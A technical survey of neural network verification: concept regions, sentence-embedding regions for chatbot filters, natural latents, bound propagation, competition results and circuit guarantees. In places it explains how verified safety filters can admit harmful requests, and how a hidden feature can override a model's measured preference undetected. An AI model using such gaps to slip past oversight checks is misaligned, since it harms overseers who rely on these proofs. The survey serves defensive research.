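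They also tried to verify CLIP itself, with 37 specifications for trucks and 32 for cars, and found a counterexample every time. The researchers suggest that either CLIP has a fault or the boxes were too permissive. The largest boxes let each of the 512 entries lie up to two standard deviations from the class average. If the entries were independent and normally distributed, only about one image in 20 billion would meet all 512 conditions. The entries vary together, so the real share must be higher, but a box like this can leave out most real images and still contain a great many points that no image produces. The researchers generated pictures from the centre of the box for cars, and these had recognisable features of cars, but this doesn't show how many photographs of cars fall inside the box.

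#### What has to be trusted

This method depends on CLIP's directions and the map being accurate. To test them, Mangal and colleagues measured how often each comparison held on test images of the relevant class, since a low rate would reveal a problem. The rates were high for cars and trucks, except for truck comparisons involving the concept "text", where they were low.

A high rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose ResNet18 represents nothing about a truck except that it is a truck, and the map sends every truck to the same typical point in CLIP's space. The reading for wheels at that point will be higher than the reading for ears, so the comparison will hold on every test image even though ResNet18 doesn't represent wheels. A better test would check whether the reading for wheels drops when a truck's wheels are out of view. RIVAL10 labels the attributes in each image, so this test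 is possible.

It can also be hard to tell whether an error comes from the map or from the model. ResNet18 classified one photograph of a plane as "ship", while CLIP labeled it "plane". When the researchers mapped ResNet18's activation into CLIP's space, the result was still "ship". They present this as evidence that the two spaces don't line up perfectly. But if ResNet18 represents the plane as a ship, then "ship" is the correct reading of ResNet18. Or its activation may contain enough information to identify the plane, and the map loses it. The photograph alone doesn't show which of these happened.

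The same problems would arise for preferences. We could build a direction for "harmful" from a text encoder's vectors for sentences about harm, then fit a map from a language model's activations to the encoder's vector space. A theorem that uses this direction would be about how the encoder represents harm, and would depend on the fitted map.

### Regions around sentences

Choosing the region is harder for language than for images. Any small change to an image's pixels gives another image, but most points near a sentence's vector don't correspond to any sentence. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar et al., 2024) calls this the embedding gap, and also uses the term for a different failure, in which sentences with different meanings have nearby vectors.

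One study examined two chatbot filters. One is meant to detect when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human, and the other is meant to detect medical questions. In each filter, a network such as Sentence-BERT turns the sentence into a vector, and a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons decides the class. The researchers verified only the small classifier, checking whether it gives the right class to every vector in a region around a known sentence's vector.

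The simplest region is a cube centred on the sentence's vector. The alternative is a semantic subspace. To build one, the researchers altered a sentence by adding typing errors, changing words or rewriting it fully, and turned all the versions into vectors. They rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the vectors varied most, then took the smallest box that contained the original and its altered versions.

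They report how many regions a verifier could prove, and how many of a large set of newly altered sentences fell inside the regions. These are the results with a verifier called ERAN:

| Regions | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes reaching 0.005 each way | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes reaching 0.05 each way | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
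| Semantic subspaces | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but almost useless, because only 10 of 11,209 altered medical sentences fell inside any of them. For robot questions, the semantic subspaces have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more of the sentences, and the verifier could verify more of the subspaces. So the shape of a region matters as well as its size.

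Better tools and training raised the proved share. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of the semantic subspaces for robot questions and 61.57% of those for medical ones. The researchers then retrained the classifiers to correct the worst result they could find in each region, which raised the shares to 45.12% and 82.24%. Adding altered sentences to the training data instead didn't work, and it cut the share for medical questions to 38.22%.

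The coverage figures count sentences inside any region, whether or not the verifier proved it. In the last row of the table, for example, the single box contains half of the robot questions but has no proof. After retraining, 47.67% of the altered robot questions lay in some semantic subspace, but the verifier had proved fewer than half of those subspaces. If the proved subspaces contained a proportionate share of these questions, the proofs would cover roughly a fifth of all the altered robot questions. The altered sentences also came from the same kinds of edits that produced the regions, so the figures measure coverage of variations on known questions, and users will phrase some questions in ways nobody anticipated.

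#### Verified regions with the wrong sentences in them

A verified region can contain a sentence of the wrong class even when the proof is correct. In one sentence from the robot dataset, the user says they like talking to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. When Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase it, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This question is no longer about whether the chatbot is human, but if its vector lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will treat it as if it were.

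The method therefore depends on both the network that produces the vectors and the procedure that edits the sentences being correct. Some of the simpler edits are also doubtful. For example, one rule changes a verb's tense, so that a user asks the chatbot whether it was a chatbot instead of whether it is one.

One can expose these errors by collecting sentences from the other class and checking whether any of their vectors fall in a verified region. Casadio and colleagues argue that every paper in the field should report how often this happens, alongside the share of regions proved and the share of sentences inside them. They also shrink their larger regions to exclude known sentences of the wrong class, but this can't exclude sentences nobody has collected.

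How much such an error matters depends on what the region is for. If the filter marks questions that the chatbot must refuse, a stray sentence in the region causes an unnecessary refusal. If the region is supposed to contain only safe requests, a dangerous request inside it is proven to pass the filter. Similarly, a theorem that a model gives low scores to a region of "harmful options" could guarantee a low score for a harmless option, while a theorem that it gives high scores to a region of "harmless options" could guarantee a high score for a harmful one.

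### When two models must share a concept

All three methods assume that the network has something that corresponds to the person's word, but it might not. Two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal variables, a point that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous about scientific theories. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a variable in one model must be recoverable from the variables in the other.

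They consider two agents that assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, an internal variable that it doesn't observe directly. For our purposes, the first agent is a person with latent Λ and the second is a network with latent Λ′. The theorem uses two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the value of the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
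- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Both agents' latents must satisfy mediation, and a latent that also satisfies redundancy is called natural. The theorem is that if Λ is natural, then it is a function of the network's latent Λ′, whichever latent the network uses, so anyone who knew Λ′ and the right translation could work out Λ.

For example, suppose two witnesses write separate reports about the same event. Both correctly state whether anyone got hurt, and the reports have nothing else in common. Whether anyone got hurt is then a natural latent. We can determine it from either report, and once we know it, the remaining details of one report don't help us predict the other.

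Now suppose some value of the network's latent left open whether anyone got hurt. By mediation, the reports are independent given that value, so there would be some chance that the first mentions an injury and the second denies it. But the reports never disagree, so every value of the network's latent determines whether anyone got hurt. The latent may also contain other things, such as the weather at the time, so the person may not be able to recover it from their own latent. If both latents are natural, however, each determines the other.

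Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The network could use the first report, X₁, as its latent, because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. So if Λ must be a function of every latent the network might use, it must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must be a function of X₂, and together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

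#### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real reports contain mistakes, so the theorem has an approximate version. It measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. Suppose mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits, and someone who has seen only one part of the world is left with at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the person's latent. Then someone who knows the network's latent has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the person's latent.

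Suppose injuries are as likely as not, mediation holds exactly, and each report is wrong 1% of the time. One report leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether an injury occurred, so the bound is 0.16 bits and the network's latent nearly determines the answer. If each report is wrong 10% of the time, one report leaves 0.47 bits and the bound is 0.94 bits. There was only 1 bit of uncertainty before any report, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing in this case.

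Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities usually agree. If we see only the second batch, we have on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates between the batches, so by the theorem it determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the majority isn't itself a natural latent. Knowing that heads came up more often doesn't make the batches independent, because a large majority in one still suggests a large majority in the other.

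### Whether networks and values meet the conditions

An exact natural latent exists for two parts of the world only if they share some quantity that can be determined from either part alone and are otherwise independent. The temperature of a gas approximately meets these conditions, because a thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the container and the detailed motions in distant parts are unrelated. It is much less clear that "harm" meets them. If two witnesses disagree about whether a humiliating remark counts as harm, their reports don't determine a common answer.

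The agents must also make the same predictions about the two parts of the world. The approximate version of the theorem relaxes the mediation and redundancy conditions but still assumes this agreement. If a language model and a person disagree about how often descriptions of pranks lead to descriptions of injuries, the theorem doesn't apply to that pair of observations. It may still apply to other pairs, because the agents need to agree only about the two parts in question.

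Even when all the theorem's assumptions hold, its conclusion is weaker than a verifier needs, because "Λ is a function of Λ′" allows any function, however complicated. Since the first report counts as a latent, a network that only stored the report would satisfy the theorem. In the same sense, a photograph determines whether it contains a stop sign, but a linear probe on the pixels won't find the sign. To write a specification in terms of w · h, someone still has to locate the concept in the network and show that a simple function can read it.

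Translation also doesn't preserve sign. Two latents count as equivalent if each determines the other, so harm and minus harm count as the same latent. A network that seeks harm and one that avoids it could therefore share the same concept of harm. The theorem might help establish what "harm" refers to in both a person and a network, but it can't show whether either of them seeks or avoids it.

By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a person's choices don't determine their values, because the same pattern of choice fits a goal and its exact opposite equally well. The natural latent shared by two long records of those choices is therefore the pattern, not the values. Each record might be enough to estimate the pattern, just as either batch of flips is enough to estimate the bias of a coin, but not to estimate how much weight the person gives to help and to harm. A network could represent the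 pattern accurately and attribute either goal to the person.

Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect shared concepts in practice. A natural latent contains the least information that explains the connection between two parts of the world, so a system with limited capacity should tend to represent it. Children learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the concepts. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar representations. Levine calls natural latents a first answer to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express, and mentions another approach, Sam Eisenstat's "condensation". But the worked examples in *Natural Latents* are coins, dice, gases and random processes. Applying the theorem to the preference vector in Gemma would first require choosing two sets of observations and measuring how nearly the conditions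 hold for them.

Redundancy suggests a practical check on the faulty harm reading. If separate pieces of evidence can each reveal harm, then a second program that never sees the description, and works from the injury records of similar options, should give roughly the same number as the first. For the euphemistic option, the first program would give 0.05 and the second about 0.5, and the disagreement would reveal the error. If the second program also read the description, it could make the same mistake, and the two readings would agree.

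## Proving the claim for every point in a region

Once a researcher has a score, evidence of what it represents and a claim about how it orders options, a verifier has to show that no pair of options violates the claim. In the toy model, help a is between 0.5 and 1, harm b is between 0 and 1, and the score is u = h1 − h2, where h1 = max(0, a − b) and h2 = max(0, a + b). The earlier claim was that every option with harm at most 0.1 outscores every option with harm at least 0.5. We can prove this by finding a lower bound on the low-harm scores that exceeds an upper bound on the high-harm scores.

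### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation replaces each number with an interval that must contain it, then passes the intervals through the network. At low harm, a − b lies between 0.4 and 1, and a + b between 0.5 and 1.1. Both are positive, so h1 and h2 have the same ranges. Combining the smallest h1 with the largest h2 gives a lower bound of −0.7 on the score, and the opposite combination gives an upper bound of 0.5. At high harm, h1 lies between 0 and 0.5 and h2 between 1 and 2, so scores lie between −2 and −0.5. The two score ranges overlap, so they neither prove nor disprove the claim.

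No low-harm option scores −0.7, because that score needs an h1 of 0.4, which requires help of 0.5, and an h2 of 1.1, which requires help of 1. Intervals don't track how h1 and h2 both depend on help, and the resulting error can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced a more careful method with intervals in part of the calculation on some digit classifiers. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

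### Linear bounds

A more careful method keeps each quantity as a formula in the inputs for as long as it can. At low harm, both a − b and a + b are positive, so max(0, z) leaves them unchanged and

u = (a − b) − (a + b) = −2b

Help cancels out, and since b is at most 0.1, the score is at least −0.2. This is above the interval bound of −0.5 for high harm, which proves the claim with a margin of 0.3.

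At high harm, a − b can have either sign, so no single linear formula gives h1. A method called CROWN encloses max(0, z) between two straight lines instead. If z lies between l < 0 and m > 0, the upper line is:

max(0, z) ≤ m(z − l) / (m − l)

Here l = −0.5 and m = 0.5, so h1 is at most 0.5(a − b) + 0.25. Subtracting a + b gives u ≤ 0.25 − 0.5a − 1.5b, which is largest when a and b are both 0.5. The high-harm scores are therefore at most −0.75, and the margin rises to 0.55.

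### Splitting into cases

The rest of the error comes from treating the cases a ≥ b and a < b together. If a ≥ b, then u = −2b, which is at most −1. If a < b, then h1 = 0 and u = −(a + b), which is also at most −1 because both numbers are at least 0.5. The margin is now 0.8, and no proof can establish a larger one, because an option with harm 0.1 scores −0.2 and an option with help 0.5 and harm 0.5 scores −1.

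A verifier can also split the inputs. If we split the range of help for the low-harm options in half, intervals give a lower bound of −0.45 in each half, which is just enough to prove the claim without any algebra.

| Method | Low-harm scores at least | High-harm scores at most | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.7 | −0.5 | no proof |
| Intervals, with help split in half at low harm | −0.45 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
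| Exact formula at low harm, intervals at high harm | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Linear bounds | −0.2 | −0.75 | 0.55 |
| Case splitting | −0.2 | −1 | 0.8 |

Most leading verifiers combine bounds with splitting, which is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, splits any case the bounds don't decide, and repeats until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. If n neurons could have either sign, there may be up to 2ⁿ cases, so a tighter bound that settles a case early can save a lot of computation. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) reduces the number of cases by working backwards from the specification, repeatedly shrinking the set of inputs it considers to those that might still violate the claim.

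### Exact solvers

One can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver as a list of constraints. To express h = max(0, z) for z between −0.5 and 0.5, we add a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 0.5d, h ≤ z + 0.5(1 − d)

When d = 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and when d = 0, they force h to be 0. The solver then searches for a low-harm option and a high-harm option that are in the wrong order. If it proves that no such pair exists, the claim is true. If we let d be any number from 0 to 1, adding the last two constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 0.5, which is CROWN's upper line. So the linear bound is a version of the exact problem in which neurons don't have to be either on or off.

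We could bound the two groups of options separately because the options vary independently. This doesn't work for the claim that, when two options are equally helpful, the less harmful one never scores lower. Both options can then take almost any score, so their ranges overlap, and the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together. Until this year, the field's standard specification format could not refer to the same network twice. The new version can express such claims, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

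### Why attention is harder

In the transformers behind language models, an attention head gives each token a score s, converts the scores into weights by dividing each eˢ by the sum of them all, and uses those weights to average information from the tokens. Each weight depends on every score, so bounding each weight with a separate interval loses a lot of information. Suppose a verifier computes that the first token's weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the third's is at least 0.1. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But the weights add up to 1, so the second can be at most 0.4, and the first token always gets the most attention.

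*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. It finds the lowest possible weighted average when each token has a fixed value and a score within a given range. This minimum occurs when some number of the lowest-valued tokens have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. With 49 tokens, the verifier therefore needs to check 50 combinations instead of 2⁴⁹.

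They tested this on small attention models that classify handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.03. For a model that splits the image into 16 tokens and only has to distinguish 0 from 1, the share of correctly classified images they could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. For a similar model with all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also proved that no method can get a better bound from the score ranges alone, so any further improvement has to use information about which scores can occur together.

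### Choosing the region

In the toy model, two numbers describe each option, so a proof can cover all of them. Nobody can write down a similar description of all realistic images or prompts, so researchers prove claims about a more convenient region.

The region is often a ball or box around a known activation, because the verifier can then skip all the earlier layers. One example is the square that extends 0.3 in each direction from the toy activation (0.7, 1.1). Like the larger square from earlier, it contains points that no option produces, such as (1, 0.8). It also excludes every option whose harm exceeds its help, because those have h1 = 0. Help affects the score only for those options, so a claim that help makes no difference would hold for every option in the square.

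The activations that options can produce form a four-sided shape with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 1). It fills exactly half of the smallest box around it. If help and harm are spread evenly over their ranges, a quarter of all options lie on the edge from (0, 1) to (0, 2), and a region that stops even slightly short of that edge would miss them.

A proof over a region that is too large still covers every real case, but a true claim can fail there because of points that no real input produces. If the region is too small, the proof may succeed and leave out the cases that matter. Verifiers that start from the inputs use regions that are too large, because their bounds enclose everything the inputs can produce. A region built from a sample of activations may include points that no input produces and also miss some that real inputs do produce.

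With text, proving a claim for every point in a small ball can tell us little more than running the model on the original prompt. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied balls around the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens. Their usual radii were only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the original prompt is the only text in the ball. They also built regions from sets of five paraphrases, which contain at least five real sentences. With these regions, they found a difference between two attention heads that they had missed with the balls. But such regions also contain blends of sentences that nobody could type, an example of the embedding gap.

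A finite list of prompts avoids this problem. For the 6,000 tasks in the preference experiments on Gemma, with one fixed prompt, one could prove an ordering claim by running the model on every task and checking that the lowest score in one group is above the highest in the other. Running the deployed model would avoid the mismatch between real numbers and rounded ones. The method becomes impractical when a prompt has many variable parts. A template with 10 blanks and 20 possible words for each has about 10¹³ versions.

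#### Regions from a generative model

Some changes, such as turning a head to the other side, are easy to recognise but hard to define as a set of pixels. A generative model can learn such changes from examples. Its encoder compresses an image into a point in a latent space, and its decoder turns points back into images. Decoding the points between two encoded images should produce images that change gradually from one to the other.

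Earlier researchers verified the decoder and the classifier together, which is slow and covers only images the decoder can generate. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, attached an invertible encoder to the classifier's intermediate activations. Their verifier starts with a set in the latent space, inverts the encoder to find the corresponding activations, and checks only the classifier's remaining layers. They tried three kinds of set: a line segment between two images, a range along one direction trained to represent a particular change, and a ball around an image.

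The segments were much easier to verify than the balls. For a ResNet18 that classifies 3D objects seen from different viewpoints, the verifier proved 94 of 100 segments safe and found counterexamples for the other six. The largest ball radius it could verify was 0.01, and it succeeded at that radius for fewer than 10% of queries. A segment varies in only one dimension, however many dimensions the latent space has. The verifier also analysed only two layers of activations in the ResNet18 test. The earlier layers helped to define the region, so the proof doesn't cover how they would process a new image.

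The results also depend on the generative model. On a face classifier, using the same 100 image pairs, the older method proved 61 segments safe with a small decoder. With a large decoder, it proved none safe and left 58 undecided. The new method proved between 88 and 99 safe, depending on where the researchers divided the classifier. These proofs all concern "a head turning from one side to the other", but each covers a different set of points.

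Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that they can't guarantee a latent set contains every variation it is meant to cover. The set can also contain points with no matching image. On faces, only 34% of the verifier's counterexamples still fooled the classifier after the decoder turned them into images, although a short search nearby always found one that did.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives the best overview of current verifiers. The 2026 edition had 3,373 tasks in its main track, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the specification in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. These figures don't show how often verifiers can settle a typical claim about a typical network, because the people who proposed the tasks often filtered out the easy ones or simplified the networks.

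| Network | Parameters | Property | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | label stays the same | changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values of an image |
| Generator of road images, with a network that estimates distance | up to 68 million | estimated distance to a vehicle matches the requested one | small ranges of five inputs |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | label stays the same | every pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
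| Two chatbot filters | about 4,000 each | class stays the same | boxes around sentence vectors |

The winner scored 2,344 points across 24 task sets worth at most 100 each, so it must have solved something in every set. For VGG16, however, solving a task could mean finding a counterexample instead of a proof. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The large image generator has only five inputs, while the tiny vision transformers have 3,072. The transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. Even when the images are unaltered, the transformers classify only about 60% correctly.

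Zhang and colleagues worked with much larger transformers, including the 124-million and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early language model. They tried to prove properties of attention, such as whether a head always attends most to the same token. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to repeated names. For regions of radius 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one of these heads on all 60 test prompts, but the other on only one prompt.

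These first-layer results are derived analytically, but those for deeper layers are not strict proofs. For the deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers with a linear function and add an error term. A formula bounds this error, but in practice they use a smaller estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call all their certificates sound and report that an extensive search found no counterexamples, but a sample can miss the worst case. With this method, the certified rate on the larger GPT-2 was 41.1%, and each example took about 45 minutes. None of these results concerns a preference or even the model's choice of words.

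Verifiers differ in the guarantees they give. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, which always reaches an answer for networks like the toy model if given enough time, and NNV, which has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026, the competition recorded one result from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking the required counterexample. The second-placed tool, written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, had none. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

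### How hard the problem is in general

The neurons in a ReLU network compute max(0, z), as the toy model's do. Given such a network, a box of inputs and a linear specification, deciding whether the box contains a counterexample to the specification is NP-complete. Checking a counterexample is quick, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case to find one or show that none exists.

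The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 if the choice violates this clause and 0 if it satisfies it. Inputs can also be fractions, so for each variable the network also computes a quantity such as p − max(0, 2p − 1), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that quickly settled every claim about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. VNN-COMP tests verifiers on 100 networks built on this principle, since their creator knows the right answers in advance.

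Rice's theorem sets a stronger limit for programs in general. If a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem concerns programs with unlimited time and memory, but one pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps. If a language model also has a maximum prompt length and stores its numbers with fixed precision, it has a finite number of possible prompts, and someone could in principle check them all.

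Checking every prompt individually is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, a sound verifier that can only query the model may need a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. A practical method therefore needs a set of prompts with a compact description, and a way to reason about many of them at once.

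Rice's theorem could apply to a claim about everything an agent will ever do, if the agent runs a model in a loop and can keep unlimited notes. It doesn't apply to a claim about the scores the model gives two options in a prompt of limited length.

### Does a trilemma rule out certificates?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast (running in time polynomial in the system's size) when the claim covers an AI system's full range of inputs. The first of the argument's two parts, the semantic barrier, uses the NP-completeness result and Rice's theorem. Agarwal accepts that only the NP-completeness result applies to deployed language models. This first part is correct for ReLU networks if, as is usually assumed, NP-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

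The second part, the statistical barrier, is that a fast verifier can query only a finite number of inputs, and some misaligned system will always match an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if its input exceeds θ and 0 otherwise, and it is defined as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that queries no inputs in that range can't distinguish them.

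But a verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05. This check is sound and complete, and it takes one step. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that the verifier gets information about the system only through queries. Even a verifier limited to queries can almost settle this example with one query, the input 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal avoids this problem in the lower bound on the number of missed systems by choosing the boundary after the verifier's queries are fixed, but a real verifier is given the specification in advance.

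The statistical barrier does apply to an outside auditor who can query a model but not see its weights.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bounds proved this for smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area, but not for those covering 64% or more. Agarwal sees this as the gap that the statistical barrier predicts, but the barrier doesn't apply to interval methods, which use the weights and make no queries. A simpler explanation is that the intervals are loose, as they were in the toy model. An exact method could settle whether the claim holds for the whole square, because 32 neurons divide a plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each. The claim might be false, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

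### Proofs for one model

The semantic barrier applies to procedures that must work for every network. A sound verifier that succeeds on one model is enough to certify that model, even if the verifier is incomplete. NP-completeness doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify, and we proved the toy claim in a few lines. It also doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists for a given language model.

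The difficulty of verifying a network depends partly on how the network is written. One set of VNN-COMP tasks comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. Another set uses networks with up to 67 million parameters whose special structure allows fast algorithms.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way, for which α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 claims within 1,000 seconds each. This training lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2/255 correctly classified 83.5% of unaltered images, while the same design trained for 8/255 correctly classified 57.2%. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* discusses theoretical results suggesting that a network could instead be replaced with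 a close approximation that intervals are enough to verify, but building the replacement would probably take exponential time.

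## Proving that the encoded preference determines what the model does

Suppose a researcher has proved the earlier claim that the toy model's low-harm options (harm at most 0.1) all outscore its high-harm ones (harm at least 0.5). This has no bearing on what the network chooses unless it picks the option with the higher u. Now change the last step, so that the network picks the option with the higher value of

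u + 3t

where t is some other feature of an option, such as whether its description contains a certain phrase. Suppose t was 0 for every option in every test.

Since u is always between −2 and 0, an option with t = 1 has a total of at least 1, while an option with t = 0 has a total of at most 0. Adding the phrase to the more harmful option therefore makes it win. For example, an option with help 0.5 and harm 1 has u = −1.5 and, with the phrase, a total of 1.5, so it beats an option without the phrase that has help 0.9, harm 0.05 and a total of −0.1.

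Every theorem about u is still true, as with the earlier bonus for whichever option comes first. On the test options, u also predicts every choice, and steering u changes the choices. The model's real utility may be better described as u + 3t, but the researcher still needs a way to discover that a term is missing, and steering doesn't provide one. In Gemma, adding the preference vector changed almost every choice, but removing it changed very few, so something else in the network can also produce the choices.

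### Agreement between a circuit and the whole network

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim accounts for a given behaviour. To test the claim, they patch every other component with substitute values and compare the output with the full network's, usually on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses a verifier to prove that the two outputs agree throughout a region.

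Let f(x) be the full network's output for input x. Let f_C(x; r) be the output when the circuit C runs on x and the other components have the values r. The input guarantee fixes r, for instance at zero, and requires:

for all x in D: |f_C(x; r) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here D is a set of small boxes around known inputs, and δ is the tolerance.

In the toy model, suppose the circuit contains everything that produces u, and we replace the contribution from t with zero. The circuit outputs u and the full network outputs u + 3t, so the error is 3t. The circuit passes if t = 0 throughout the region, but if the region includes t = 1, it fails for any tolerance below 3. A box that extends 0.01 in each direction from a test option only includes values of t up to 0.01, where the error is 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit therefore passes on a box around every test option, even though it omits a feature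 that can override u completely.

When the region is large enough, the input guarantee lets us extend a theorem about u to the model's choices. The earlier bounds show that u is at least −0.2 for low-harm options and at most −1 for high-harm options. If the full network's total is always within δ of u, and δ is less than 0.4, the model must choose the low-harm option over the high-harm one.

Fixing the other components at zero can be misleading, because zero may be a value they never take. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model choosing between two possible capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions made almost no difference. These neurons had nearly the same values whatever the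 question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular city.

The patching guarantee addresses this problem. It keeps x fixed at a known input and lets the other components take any values that some input z in the region produces:

for all z in D: |f_C(x; r(z)) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here r(z) denotes the other components' values when the network runs on z. For a test option with t = 0, the full network's total is u. If D includes t = 1, the patched total becomes u + 3, so the error is again 3. If D contains only t = 0, the patching guarantee doesn't rule out the problem either.

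### How a standard verifier checks both guarantees

Both guarantees compare a network with part of itself, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and that part into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding.

The proof of the input guarantee uses a combined network, which feeds the same input to the full network and to a copy of the circuit. In the copy, constants replace the components outside the circuit. The combined network outputs both results, and the verifier checks that their difference stays within the tolerance. For the toy model, the combined network would take help, harm and t as inputs and output u + 3t from the full network and u from the copy.

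Checking the patching guarantee requires two inputs, z and x. The full network runs on z, the copy runs on x, and extra connections carry the values of the full network's non-circuit components into the copy. The verifier lets z vary over the region and compares the copy's output with f(x), which the researchers compute beforehand. A version with three branches checks both guarantees at once.

Bounding the two outputs separately isn't enough, as with the earlier claim about two equally helpful options. When t = 0, the toy model's outputs are always identical, but separate interval bounds allow a difference of 2.5.

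### Results on image networks

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and go through its components once, from the last layer to the first. They remove a component if the verifier proves that the remaining network still meets the guarantee. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a simpler check that only tested agreement on a batch of three inputs. They then used the verifier to check how many of the resulting circuits met the guarantee throughout the region.

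The table gives the results for the input guarantee. The components are neurons for the digit task and image filters for the other tasks. The last task is to estimate a control value for a taxiing aircraft from an image of the runway.

| Task | Components | Box extends each way | Tolerance | Sampled circuit size | Certified circuit size | Sampled circuits that held | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
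| Handwritten digits | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Colour photographs | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each on average. All the certified circuits held, as they had to, because the procedure never removes a component without a proof. The comparison also favours certification, since three inputs are a very small sample. A baseline that searched the boxes for disagreements would probably have done better.

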